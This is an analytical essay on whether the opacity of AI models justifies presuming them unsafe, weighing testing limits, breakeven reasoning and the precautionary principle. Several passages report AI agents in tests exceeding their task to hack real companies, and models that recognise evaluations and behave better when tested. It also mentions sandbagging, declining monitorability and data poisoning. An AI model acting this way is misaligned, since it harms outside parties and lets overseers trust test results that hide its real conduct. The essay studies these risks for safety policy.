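| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

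Suppose a mail provider wants to be confident that its filter junks fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate messages. It needs to run about 3,000 legitimate messages through the filter and find that none are junked. Two people could sort that many by hand in a day. The messages have to be independent, though, because 3,000 copies of the same newsletter amount to a single trial.

Three thousand tests without a failure are as strong evidence about Gmail's Transformer as about a filter that uses a table of words, so opacity doesn't make failure rates of this size any harder to test for.

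### Failures that must be extremely rare

Testing is much less useful when even very rare failures are unacceptable. US aviation guidance asks for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, testing would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure to show that a system meets the standard.

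Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With one copy, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and test budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

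They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. But that tenth of a second has to include checking the answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers did this. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.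 A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence about the repaired program. This is a greater worry when a neural network is retrained, because retraining can change every weight at once.

### What prior knowledge adds

Engineers do trust some things that they have tested only briefly, because they already know a lot about the design. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much such knowledge is worth by treating confidence as a probability that changes with evidence. An observer who starts in complete ignorance and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing should give the following chance that it will run for another t hours:

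chance of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half. Likewise, an even chance of a further billion hours without failure requires a billion such hours first. This requirement is weaker than the rule of three, but just as impractical.

Enough prior knowledge can shorten the testing needed. In one of their examples, the observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. For that test to be enough, the observer must already have thought the odds were nearly even before it began.

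In other branches of engineering, that belief can come from a well-tested theory, a simple design, or a small change to an old design with a good record. Safety margins help too. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold five, so one severe test covers many mild cases. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on a third that seems to lie between them.

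The developer's record is a weak substitute. If all n products made by a method have succeeded, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the estimated chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 11/12, which is far too low for an aircraft.

All of these results concern ordinary programs, which people wrote and could read, but inspection had not solved the problem for those programs either. Littlewood and Strigini note that a mathematical proof about a program can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description, which may not match the program's real surroundings. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood applications, but in 1993 they knew of none that qualified. An advocate who wants near-certainty about frontier models is therefore asking for something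 that engineers couldn't show for much simpler software whose code they could read.

Still, reading a system's design is one of the main ways to gain justified confidence in it before testing, and developers of opaque systems mostly can't do that.

In the later article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more testing, but they maintain that the basic limits remain. With enough simulated hours, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct. Some readers assumed that the two had set a fixed numerical limit, which they deny. How much anyone can show about a system's reliability depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

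Another option is to design the system so that its software need not be so reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time of the 1993 paper did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Worden's outer controls for neural networks follow the same principle. If an independent mechanism stops most dangerous outputs, testers can tolerate a higher failure rate in the network.

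### A spam filter

A spam filter meets the four conditions fairly well. The provider can draw its test messages from real mail. The filter has only two outputs, inbox and junk, and a person can usually tell which is right. Most users can live with an occasional mistake. The filter also has little opportunity to behave differently in a test, because a copy of a real message with the same sender information is the same input as the original.

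Spammers change their methods, so last month's mail may not resemble next month's, and the provider has to keep testing on new messages. The rule of three also bounds only the average error rate on ordinary mail. It doesn't cover a spammer who tries thousands of wordings until one gets through, so the provider also needs testers who deliberately attack the filter. Neither kind of testing requires reading the weights. Premise 2 is therefore false of a filter that passes both, at least if knowing means having good evidence.

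### A recommender system

Recommenders are a harder case, even though the large platforms constantly test them on real users. A platform can show a new version of its feed to some users and compare their clicks, replies and complaints with everyone else's. This gives excellent evidence on narrow questions, such as whether the feed shows people posts they have muted.

The harms that worry critics most are slower. Suppose a feed makes political argument a little angrier over several years. No single recommendation would be a failure that a tester could count. The model could still score perfectly on an accuracy test, which checks whether users liked or shared what it predicted they would. Users also affect one another, so if people in the new version's group post angrier messages, people in the comparison group read them too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. When the effects spread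 through a whole society, testers have in effect a single trial and no unaffected group to compare it with.

Inspection wouldn't fill this gap, because even a fully readable model wouldn't show how reading the posts it selects affects people over years. That evidence has to come from studying the users, so opacity is only a small part of the difficulty.

### A frontier agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. All four conditions are harder to meet for an agent built on a frontier model.

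People use agents for so many kinds of work that no one can build a test set that represents future use as well as a sample of mail does for a spam filter. Making tests more realistic can also make them dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a test of their hacking ability, since a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the agents in a small number of runs went beyond their task and used that access against real targets. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. Such controls protect outsiders, but they can also make a test less realistic.

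An AI agent can produce an unbounded range of outputs. It might write a thousand lines of code or send a message to a stranger, and an expert can need hours to judge one run. The exception that Butler and Finelli found for systems with quick tests therefore does not apply.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure could do. *Affirmative safety* offered 1 in 100,000 as an example limit for the risk that AI leads to a major biological-weapons threat. That limit applies to everything the developer does, not to a single conversation, so 300,000 clean trials would not be enough to show that the developer meets it. If a model will hold a billion conversations and any one of them could lead to the disaster, the risk per conversation must stay below 1 in 100 trillion to keep the total below 1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing would take about 300 trillion clean conversations.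 Other barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials, would reduce the number, but no plausible set of tests comes close to this size.

Current models still make mistakes often enough for much smaller tests to detect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and across the variants in a family. Each of the five could solve at least one question in every family, so the failures came more from inconsistency than from a total lack of ability.

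These rates don't measure failure in ordinary use, because each family started with a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception was involved in 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and the questions took a single exchange, with no tools. But Kelly and colleagues give good evidence that language models lack continuity, as Littlewood and Strigini said of software, since success on one question does not guarantee success on a near copy. Small error rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, finishes 20 steps without an error only about 54 per cent of the time.

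### Models that recognise tests

A tester could in principle deal with inconsistency by running more trials, but this doesn't help if the model can detect tests and behaves differently during them.

Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models a few short questions about each of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. One question was whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

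In 2025, Needham and co-authors reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Their best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

Such scores depend on the details of the method. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared tended to classify records written by Claude as real use, which can change the ranking unless researchers correct for it. More importantly, they asked the models directly whether a record came from real use. A model that answers correctly when asked may never raise the question unprompted, or may raise it and behave no differently.

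Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed. In 2025 Anthropic altered the internal numerical values of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to remark that it was being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that in some cases the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to tempt it. Its good behaviour before the change had apparently depended partly on recognising the tests. The rate of remarks about being tested had also risen from 20 to 80 per cent as Anthropic trained the model. That rate is only a lower bound on how often the model recognised a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

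However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and co-authors that found reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites a study that found recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on test scores can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A high score for detecting tests therefore doesn't prove that a model games them.

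*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one frontier model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. To see why an evaluator might do that, suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90 per cent of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the upper limit on its failure rate there is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who does not know what share of the tests the model recognised cannot calculate a limit. A model may also behave worse in a simulation than it would in a real situation, or deliberately perform below its ability.

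Partial inspection can help when a model behaves differently under test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and co-authors trained a model to do this. They then found and changed the part of its internal activity linked to recognising tests, which made it behave during tests as it did with real users. They didn't need to understand the whole network. But they knew what the right result looked like because they had trained the difference in behaviour into the model themselves, and a developer who tries the same thing on a frontier model wouldn't know that.

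### Evidence from release and monitoring

Defenders of frontier developers can reply that a company can also gather evidence after release, by giving a model to a few users, watching what happens, and widening access if nothing goes wrong. Observing real use avoids the risk that test conditions differ from real ones, or that the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Some products have earned trust this way. Statistics from many Bell telephone switches in service reportedly showed that they met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

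Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a related argument that companies should publish rough safety rules early and revise them as they learn, because waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake in Anthropic and OpenAI. He also concedes that solid evidence on whether AI can help people make biological weapons may be unavailable until models that can do so exist, and that by then the danger may be substantial. This limits the argument for early release.

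Staged release works best when the stages are small and the company can survive and correct any failures. Under the formula for an observer who starts in ignorance, a model that has run for a million hours without failure has about a 9 per cent chance of failing in the next 100,000 hours. If the next stage is instead ten million hours, the chance is about 91 per cent. A mail provider can accept those odds because its users will retrieve lost messages from the junk folder. But when nobody can undo a failure, observing it during release comes too late to be useful.

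Monitoring also depends on somebody noticing the failures, a problem drug regulators have long faced. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that happen to come in after a drug goes on sale. It recommends the rule of three, based on the number of patients studied, even though this can overstate the frequency. Users of an agent may likewise not notice harm it has done, or may notice but not report it. This obstacle is growing, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

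Premise 2 is therefore too broad, but an advocate can replace it with a narrower claim: if nobody can inspect a system, and neither tests nor careful release can make up for that, nobody knows it to be safe. It no longer applies to Gmail's filter, but it still applies to a frontier agent that might behave well only when it recognises a test. Opacity matters most in cases like the agent's, where testing fails but developers who could read the model would see whether it treats tests differently from real use.

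## How opacity and the size of possible harm together set the default

Under premise 3, the law should presume a frontier agent unsafe if nobody knows it to be safe. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm the agent could do and how much people would lose without it, neither of which is part of premise 3.

### A rule for withholding a system

Let p be the probability that a system causes serious harm if its developer releases it, and let H be the size of that harm. Let D be the cost of withholding the system until the developer has shown it to be safe, including the benefits that people miss while they wait. Releasing the system costs pH in harm on average, and withholding it costs D, so a simple rule is to withhold the system if:

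pH > D

Dividing both sides by H gives p > D/H, so D/H is the break-even probability, above which withholding is worth its cost.

Opacity affects p. A developer who could read a system might be able to put p at one in a thousand, but a developer who can't may only be able to give a range. There are three possibilities:

- Even the highest p in the range makes pH smaller than D. The developer can release the system, and its opacity doesn't matter.
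- Even the lowest p makes pH larger than D. The developer bears the burden of proof, and would bear it without any appeal to opacity.
- The range includes the break-even probability. Reading the system might then settle the question, so opacity matters.

The figures in this table are invented, in dollars, to show one case of each kind.

| System | H | Range of p | Range of pH | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
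| Spam filter | 1 million | Up to 0.5 | Up to 500,000 | 2 million |
| Autopilot with a known fault | 10 billion | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 billion to 3 billion | 100 million |
| Frontier model | 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 | 1 million to 10 billion | 1 billion |

The spam filter's maker doesn't have to provide evidence, even if the harm is certain, because H is smaller than D. The autopilot's maker must show that the fault is gone, however well engineers understand the software. The frontier model's break-even probability is 1 in 1,000, well inside the range for p. If researchers could read the model and found that p was 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be 10 million, and the developer could release it. At 1 in 200, the expected harm would be 5 billion, and the developer would have to withhold it.

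An advocate of the presumption can therefore treat the frontier model and the spam filter differently without claiming that the filter is less opaque. But the difference comes from H and D, and opacity matters only because the frontier model's range of probabilities happens to include the break-even value.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a similar method, breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without waiting to learn where in the range they fall. If a new technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of $600 million to $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake. The method doesn't help when costs and benefits could both lie anywhere from zero to $900 billion.

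The range for p can be wide for reasons other than opacity. Suppose that a recommender system could do 100 billion dollars of harm to public debate, that p is between 0.01 and 0.5, and that withholding the system would cost 20 billion. The break-even point is then p = 0.2, which is inside the range. But most of the uncertainty is about how years of reading the feed affect people, which nobody could learn from the weights. Even perfect inspection might narrow the range only to 0.02 to 0.45, and the regulator would still be undecided. Opacity affects the decision only when inspecting the system could move the whole range to one side of the break-even point.

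### Choosing a probability within the range

A regulator still has to decide what to do about the frontier model before anyone can interpret it. It could apply the Principle of Insufficient Reason, treating all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. If every value of p from one in a million to one in a hundred is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200. The expected harm is about 5 billion, so the regulator withholds the model.

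But someone could just as well treat each order of magnitude as equally likely. Then p is as likely to lie between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average falls to about 1 in 920, and the expected harm falls to 1.09 billion, barely more than D. If D were slightly higher, this change of assumption would reverse the decision, although nobody would have learned anything new about the model. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

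Some economists deny that uncertainty poses a special problem. Milton Friedman thought that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He asks how anyone could justify choosing 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. But he thinks that total ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually set some bounds, such as between 1 and 5 per cent.

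Toxicologists deal with a similar gap by convention. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they divide the exposure that was acceptable in animal experiments by a safety factor, usually 100, to set an acceptable dose for people. The factor is a default that doesn't require believing people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals, and regulators replace it when they get better information. Regulators could likewise assume the highest plausible p for an opaque model and let its developer make the case for a lower one. Clean test results could support a lower figure by the rule of three, provided that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing.

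This default would sometimes keep a safe model off the market. With the invented figures, that mistake costs 1 billion, while releasing a model whose true p is 1 in 100 costs 10 billion on average. The default also gives developers a reason to study their models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a product is legal until somebody proves it harmful, its maker may deliberately avoid finding out whether it is.

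### How disputed figures change the answer

Nobody knows the true values of p, H and D for a frontier model, and changing any one of them can reverse the result. Each row below changes one of the invented figures for the frontier model and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Range of pH | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is 10 billion | 10,000 to 100 million | 1 billion | No burden |
| Highest p is 1 in 10,000 | 1 million to 100 million | 1 billion | No burden |
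| D is 50 billion | 1 million to 10 billion | 50 billion | No burden |
| D is 500,000 | 1 million to 10 billion | 500,000 | Burden, opaque or not |
| H is 10 quadrillion | 10 billion to 100 trillion | 1 billion | Burden, opaque or not |

Opacity could also matter for a spam filter if an emergency service used it, because a lost message could lead to a death. H might then be 10 million. With p between 0.01 and 0.5, the expected harm would be between 100,000 and 5 million, a range that includes D, which is still 2 million.

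Sceptics can argue that p is low because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. The model must have a dangerous ability, somebody or the model itself must use it to do harm, the safeguards must fail, and people must fail to stop the damage in time. If each of these has a 1 in 10 chance and they are independent, p is 1 in 10,000, too low to justify withholding the model. But these steps may not be independent, since a model with dangerous abilities may also be good at getting round safeguards. If the dangerous ability has a 1 in 10 chance, and each later step has a 1 in 3 chance once the earlier ones have happened, p is 1 in 270 and the expected harm is 3.7 billion.

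Sceptics can also point to past false alarms. Philosophers once cited nuclear power and genetically modified crops as technologies that called for strict precaution, and Sunstein thinks these examples now look badly out of date. But regulators long disregarded warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it causes lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. We can't tell from these cases whether warnings about AI will prove right.

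Events in 2026 make it harder to argue that frontier models being tested can do no harm outside the test. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models being tested broke into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported a similar break-in by a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies'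 systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These incidents show that break-ins are a realistic risk, but they are much weaker evidence about catastrophes. When a system could do several kinds of harm, the rule should add up the expected harm from each. To use invented figures again, a 1 in 10 chance of a break-in that costs $50 million adds only $5 million to the expected harm, far less than the $1 billion cost of withholding the model. The incidents matter more as evidence about larger failures, because a model that attacks a real company during a test might also do so during a task with higher stakes.

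Other sceptics accept that p may be substantial but think D is very high. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Suppose a model would help develop a treatment a year sooner and so save 5,000 lives. At $10 million a life, withholding the model for that year would cost $50 billion, which is more than the highest expected harm in the example.

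An advocate can reply that people waiting for a new model can still use older ones, so D should include only what the new model adds. But the same reasoning lowers p, because withholding a model prevents little harm if another company is about to release one that is just as dangerous.

D also depends on how long the wait lasts, and opacity can make it longer. Suppose that each year without the model costs 1 billion and nothing replaces it. If the developer needs a year to produce good enough evidence, D is 1 billion. But if nobody can read the model and no test satisfies the regulator, the wait might last 20 years and cost 20 billion, twice the highest expected harm. Opacity therefore strengthens the case for a presumption by raising the highest plausible p, but weakens it by raising D. The presumption is much easier to defend if developers have a practical way to meet the burden.

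Advocates who worry about human extinction hardly need to appeal to opacity. They might put H at 10 quadrillion dollars or more, which makes even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction worse than a delay that costs 1 billion dollars. Akash similarly argues that the worst outcome far outweighs the benefit of having safe AI some years sooner. But if H is large enough, even a very unlikely harm can justify almost any precaution.

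### The precautionary principle

Philosophers and lawyers have debated this problem for decades under the heading of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. A weaker version, adopted at the UN's 1992 environmental conference in Rio de Janeiro, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment.

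*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) draws on an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy specifies what to do. For example, "If there is some evidence that a chemical causes cancer, restrict its sale" has all three parts.

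Under the argument from opacity, people should presume a system unsafe if nobody knows it to be safe. Opacity can satisfy only this knowledge condition, since it concerns what people can find out about a system and not how much damage the system could do. The argument has no damage condition, so it also applies to a spam filter.

Adding a damage condition isn't enough if the knowledge condition remains very weak. Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution, and compared it to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. One objection to the wager is that, for all anyone knows, there is a God who punishes people for believing out of fear. Likewise, a precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe. For example, withholding a model might leave the world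 without the tool that would have stopped a pandemic. If we know only that both chances are above zero, the pH rule gives no answer either.

Requiring more evidence creates a different difficulty, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. The more evidence of a threat is required before the principle applies, the less useful the principle is when evidence is scarce, which is when people want it.

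Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known attack on the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He accepts that weak versions such as Rio's are sensible, but regards them as truisms. He argues that the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high, "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so the strong version forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Extensive drug testing before sale protects patients from bad drugs, but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

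Sunstein thinks that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, so they pay more attention to the harm a new technology may do than to the harm it may prevent. Someone who presumes a frontier model unsafe could make this mistake by overlooking the patients the model would have helped. The pH rule counts those patients in D. For any set of figures, pH is either larger than D or not, so the rule can't forbid both releasing a model and withholding it.

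Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are typically unequal. Such a version would not apply to a spam filter's mistakes.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, offered a narrower principle in 2006. He imagined a choice between two options with unknown odds. One brings either $100 or being shot, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing the second follows the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following conditions set out by the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin only when:

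- nobody has reliable information about the probabilities;
- the people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threat is realistic.

Opacity helps meet the condition about probabilities, but the others need separate evidence. Gardiner's principle exempts the spam filter because losing some email is not an unacceptable outcome. It applies to a frontier model only if a catastrophe is realistic and people care little about the benefits they would give up, which someone who puts D at 50 billion denies.

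Sunstein objects that regulators seldom face such easy choices, since avoiding a catastrophe usually costs a great deal. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, likewise thinks Gardiner avoids contradiction at the risk of triviality. Many rival rules recommend the same precaution under Gardiner's conditions, so the easy cases don't show which rule to follow when the precaution is expensive. Steel also reads Gardiner as requiring that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. Withholding one company's model would not meet that requirement if a competitor could release a similar one. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single decision rule or formula can capture precaution. That objection also applies to the pH rule.

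Steel answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportional to the threat, which means they must be consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. A rule against anything that might conceivably cause a catastrophe fails this test, because withholding a model might conceivably cause one. A rule that required some scientific evidence of danger could pass if there were evidence that releasing the model is dangerous and none that withholding it is. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test.

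Efficiency matters a great deal for frontier models, because developers can do other things besides withholding a model entirely. Suppose that releasing the model only to vetted users costs 100 million dollars and removes nine-tenths of the risk. Withholding it entirely costs another 900 million and removes the remaining tenth. With H at 1 trillion, the extra step is worth its cost only if:

0.1 × p × 1 trillion > 900 million

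If a limited release is possible, withholding the model is worthwhile only when p is above 0.9 per cent, near the top of the range. Without that option, withholding was worthwhile whenever p was above 0.1 per cent. A regulator who considers only full release and complete withholding will therefore withhold too often.

Sunstein himself came to accept a limited precautionary principle. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses and because politicians put off precautions whose benefits come much later. The dispute about frontier models is therefore largely about whether catastrophe is realistic and how much a precaution would cost.

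### Medicines that nobody fully understands

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. If doctors had withheld every treatment whose mechanism was unknown, patients would have gone without both.

Even when a drugmaker understands well how a new drug works, it has to put the drug through the same kind of trials as one whose mechanism is unknown. Researchers usually have good theoretical reasons for choosing the drugs they develop, but about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and about half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

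Acting on plausible theories has sometimes done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group.

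Opacity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a burden of proof in medicine. American dietary supplements, for example, are exempt from it even if nobody knows what they do in the body. Under the pH rule, trials help because they narrow the range of p directly, whether or not anyone can explain the result.

A frontier model is harder than a drug to assess in a trial, because the model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The harm a drug does in a trial is also mostly limited to the people who take it, whereas if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, the victims would include people who had never used the model.

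### The comparison with human judgement

Human minds are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but those reasons don't reveal what happened in the judge's brain, and hunches or biases may have played a part. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for an algorithm, one that refers to something like the system's beliefs and goals without describing its internal design.

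Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. One of their examples is the control system of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. A sensor gave a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. Explaining the crash by the system's false "belief" that the aircraft was climbing too steeply would leave out the design flaw that engineers have to fix, which was that a single faulty sensor could cause a disaster.

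Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that people bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does because they can redesign it far more easily than they can rewire a brain. This makes a higher standard the default for algorithms, though other considerations can outweigh it, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough.

The Boeing example shows how useful inspection is after a failure, but it doesn't support presuming that opaque systems are unsafe. Investigators could trace the crash to a particular design choice, so the control system was dangerous without being opaque in the sense of premise 1. Makers of spam filters are also responsible for their designs, which gives them a reason to take care but not to keep every filter off the market.

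In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill disputes an argument by Zerilli and colleagues, which Hill splits into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Under the pH rule, the second premise can be false even if the first is true, because one of two equally opaque decision makers could do far more damage than the other.

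Societies already require more proof of competence from people whose mistakes could do more harm. Anyone can give a friend advice about a headache, but a surgeon has to train for years and pass exams before operating. Both people's brains are opaque, but the surgeon has to prove competence because mistakes in surgery can kill. The evidence comes from supervised practice and tests, without anyone examining the surgeon's brain.

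Experience also lets us estimate p better for people than for a new model. Examiners have seen many trained surgeons work and know a lot about how they behave, but a new frontier model may differ from its predecessors in ways that nobody has noticed. Its developer can also run thousands of copies at once, and the copies may share a flaw, whereas a thousand surgeons are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. H can therefore be much larger for the model than for any one person, even if the model's individual decisions are no harder to explain than the person's.

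## The reply that ordinary machine learning should also carry a burden

An advocate can also accept the critic's conclusion and reply that it is reasonable to make the developers of spam filters and recommender systems show that their products are safe. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much harm these systems do and what their developers would have to show.

### An impossibility argument

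El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) give the fullest defence of something like this reply in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. They argue that no training method can produce a large model that is both highly accurate and secure. A secure model does not reveal what individuals wrote in its training data, and malicious people cannot corrupt it by planting false data (poisoning). Both kinds of security are hard to achieve when users generate most of the data, the model memorises much of it, and the users differ greatly.

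During training, each person's data pulls the weights in some direction, and the training program averages these pulls. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore study the simpler problem of computing an average securely. Suppose ten people rate a film from 0 to 10, and one of them, we don't know which, is dishonest. Nine give it 0 and one gives it 10. If the dishonest person gave the 10, the honest average is 0. If the dishonest person gave a 0, the honest ratings are eight 0s and a 10, which average about 1.1. The ten ratings are the same in both cases, so any formula gives the same answer, which must be wrong by at least 0.55 in one of them. If honest people always gave nearly the same rating, we could tell that the 10 came from the dishonest person.

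In general, suppose f of N people are dishonest and every contribution lies within a distance Δ of the centre of the scale. The worst-case error of any method is then at least:

f × Δ / (N − f)

For the film, that is 1 × 5 / 9, or about 0.55. For a model, each contribution is a list with one number per parameter, and Δ grows with the length of the list. If the model has a trillion parameters and each number is about 1 in size, Δ is a million. If one user in a thousand is malicious, the error is then at least about 1,000.

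The privacy result concerns differential privacy, a standard under which removing any one person's data must barely change the finished model. Any method that meets this standard has to blur the average. Leaving out some smaller terms, the squared error in the worst case grows at least as fast as:

(number of parameters / number of users)²

For a model with a trillion parameters and data from a billion users, this is 1,000², or a million. High accuracy would require many more users than parameters, and there aren't enough people on Earth.

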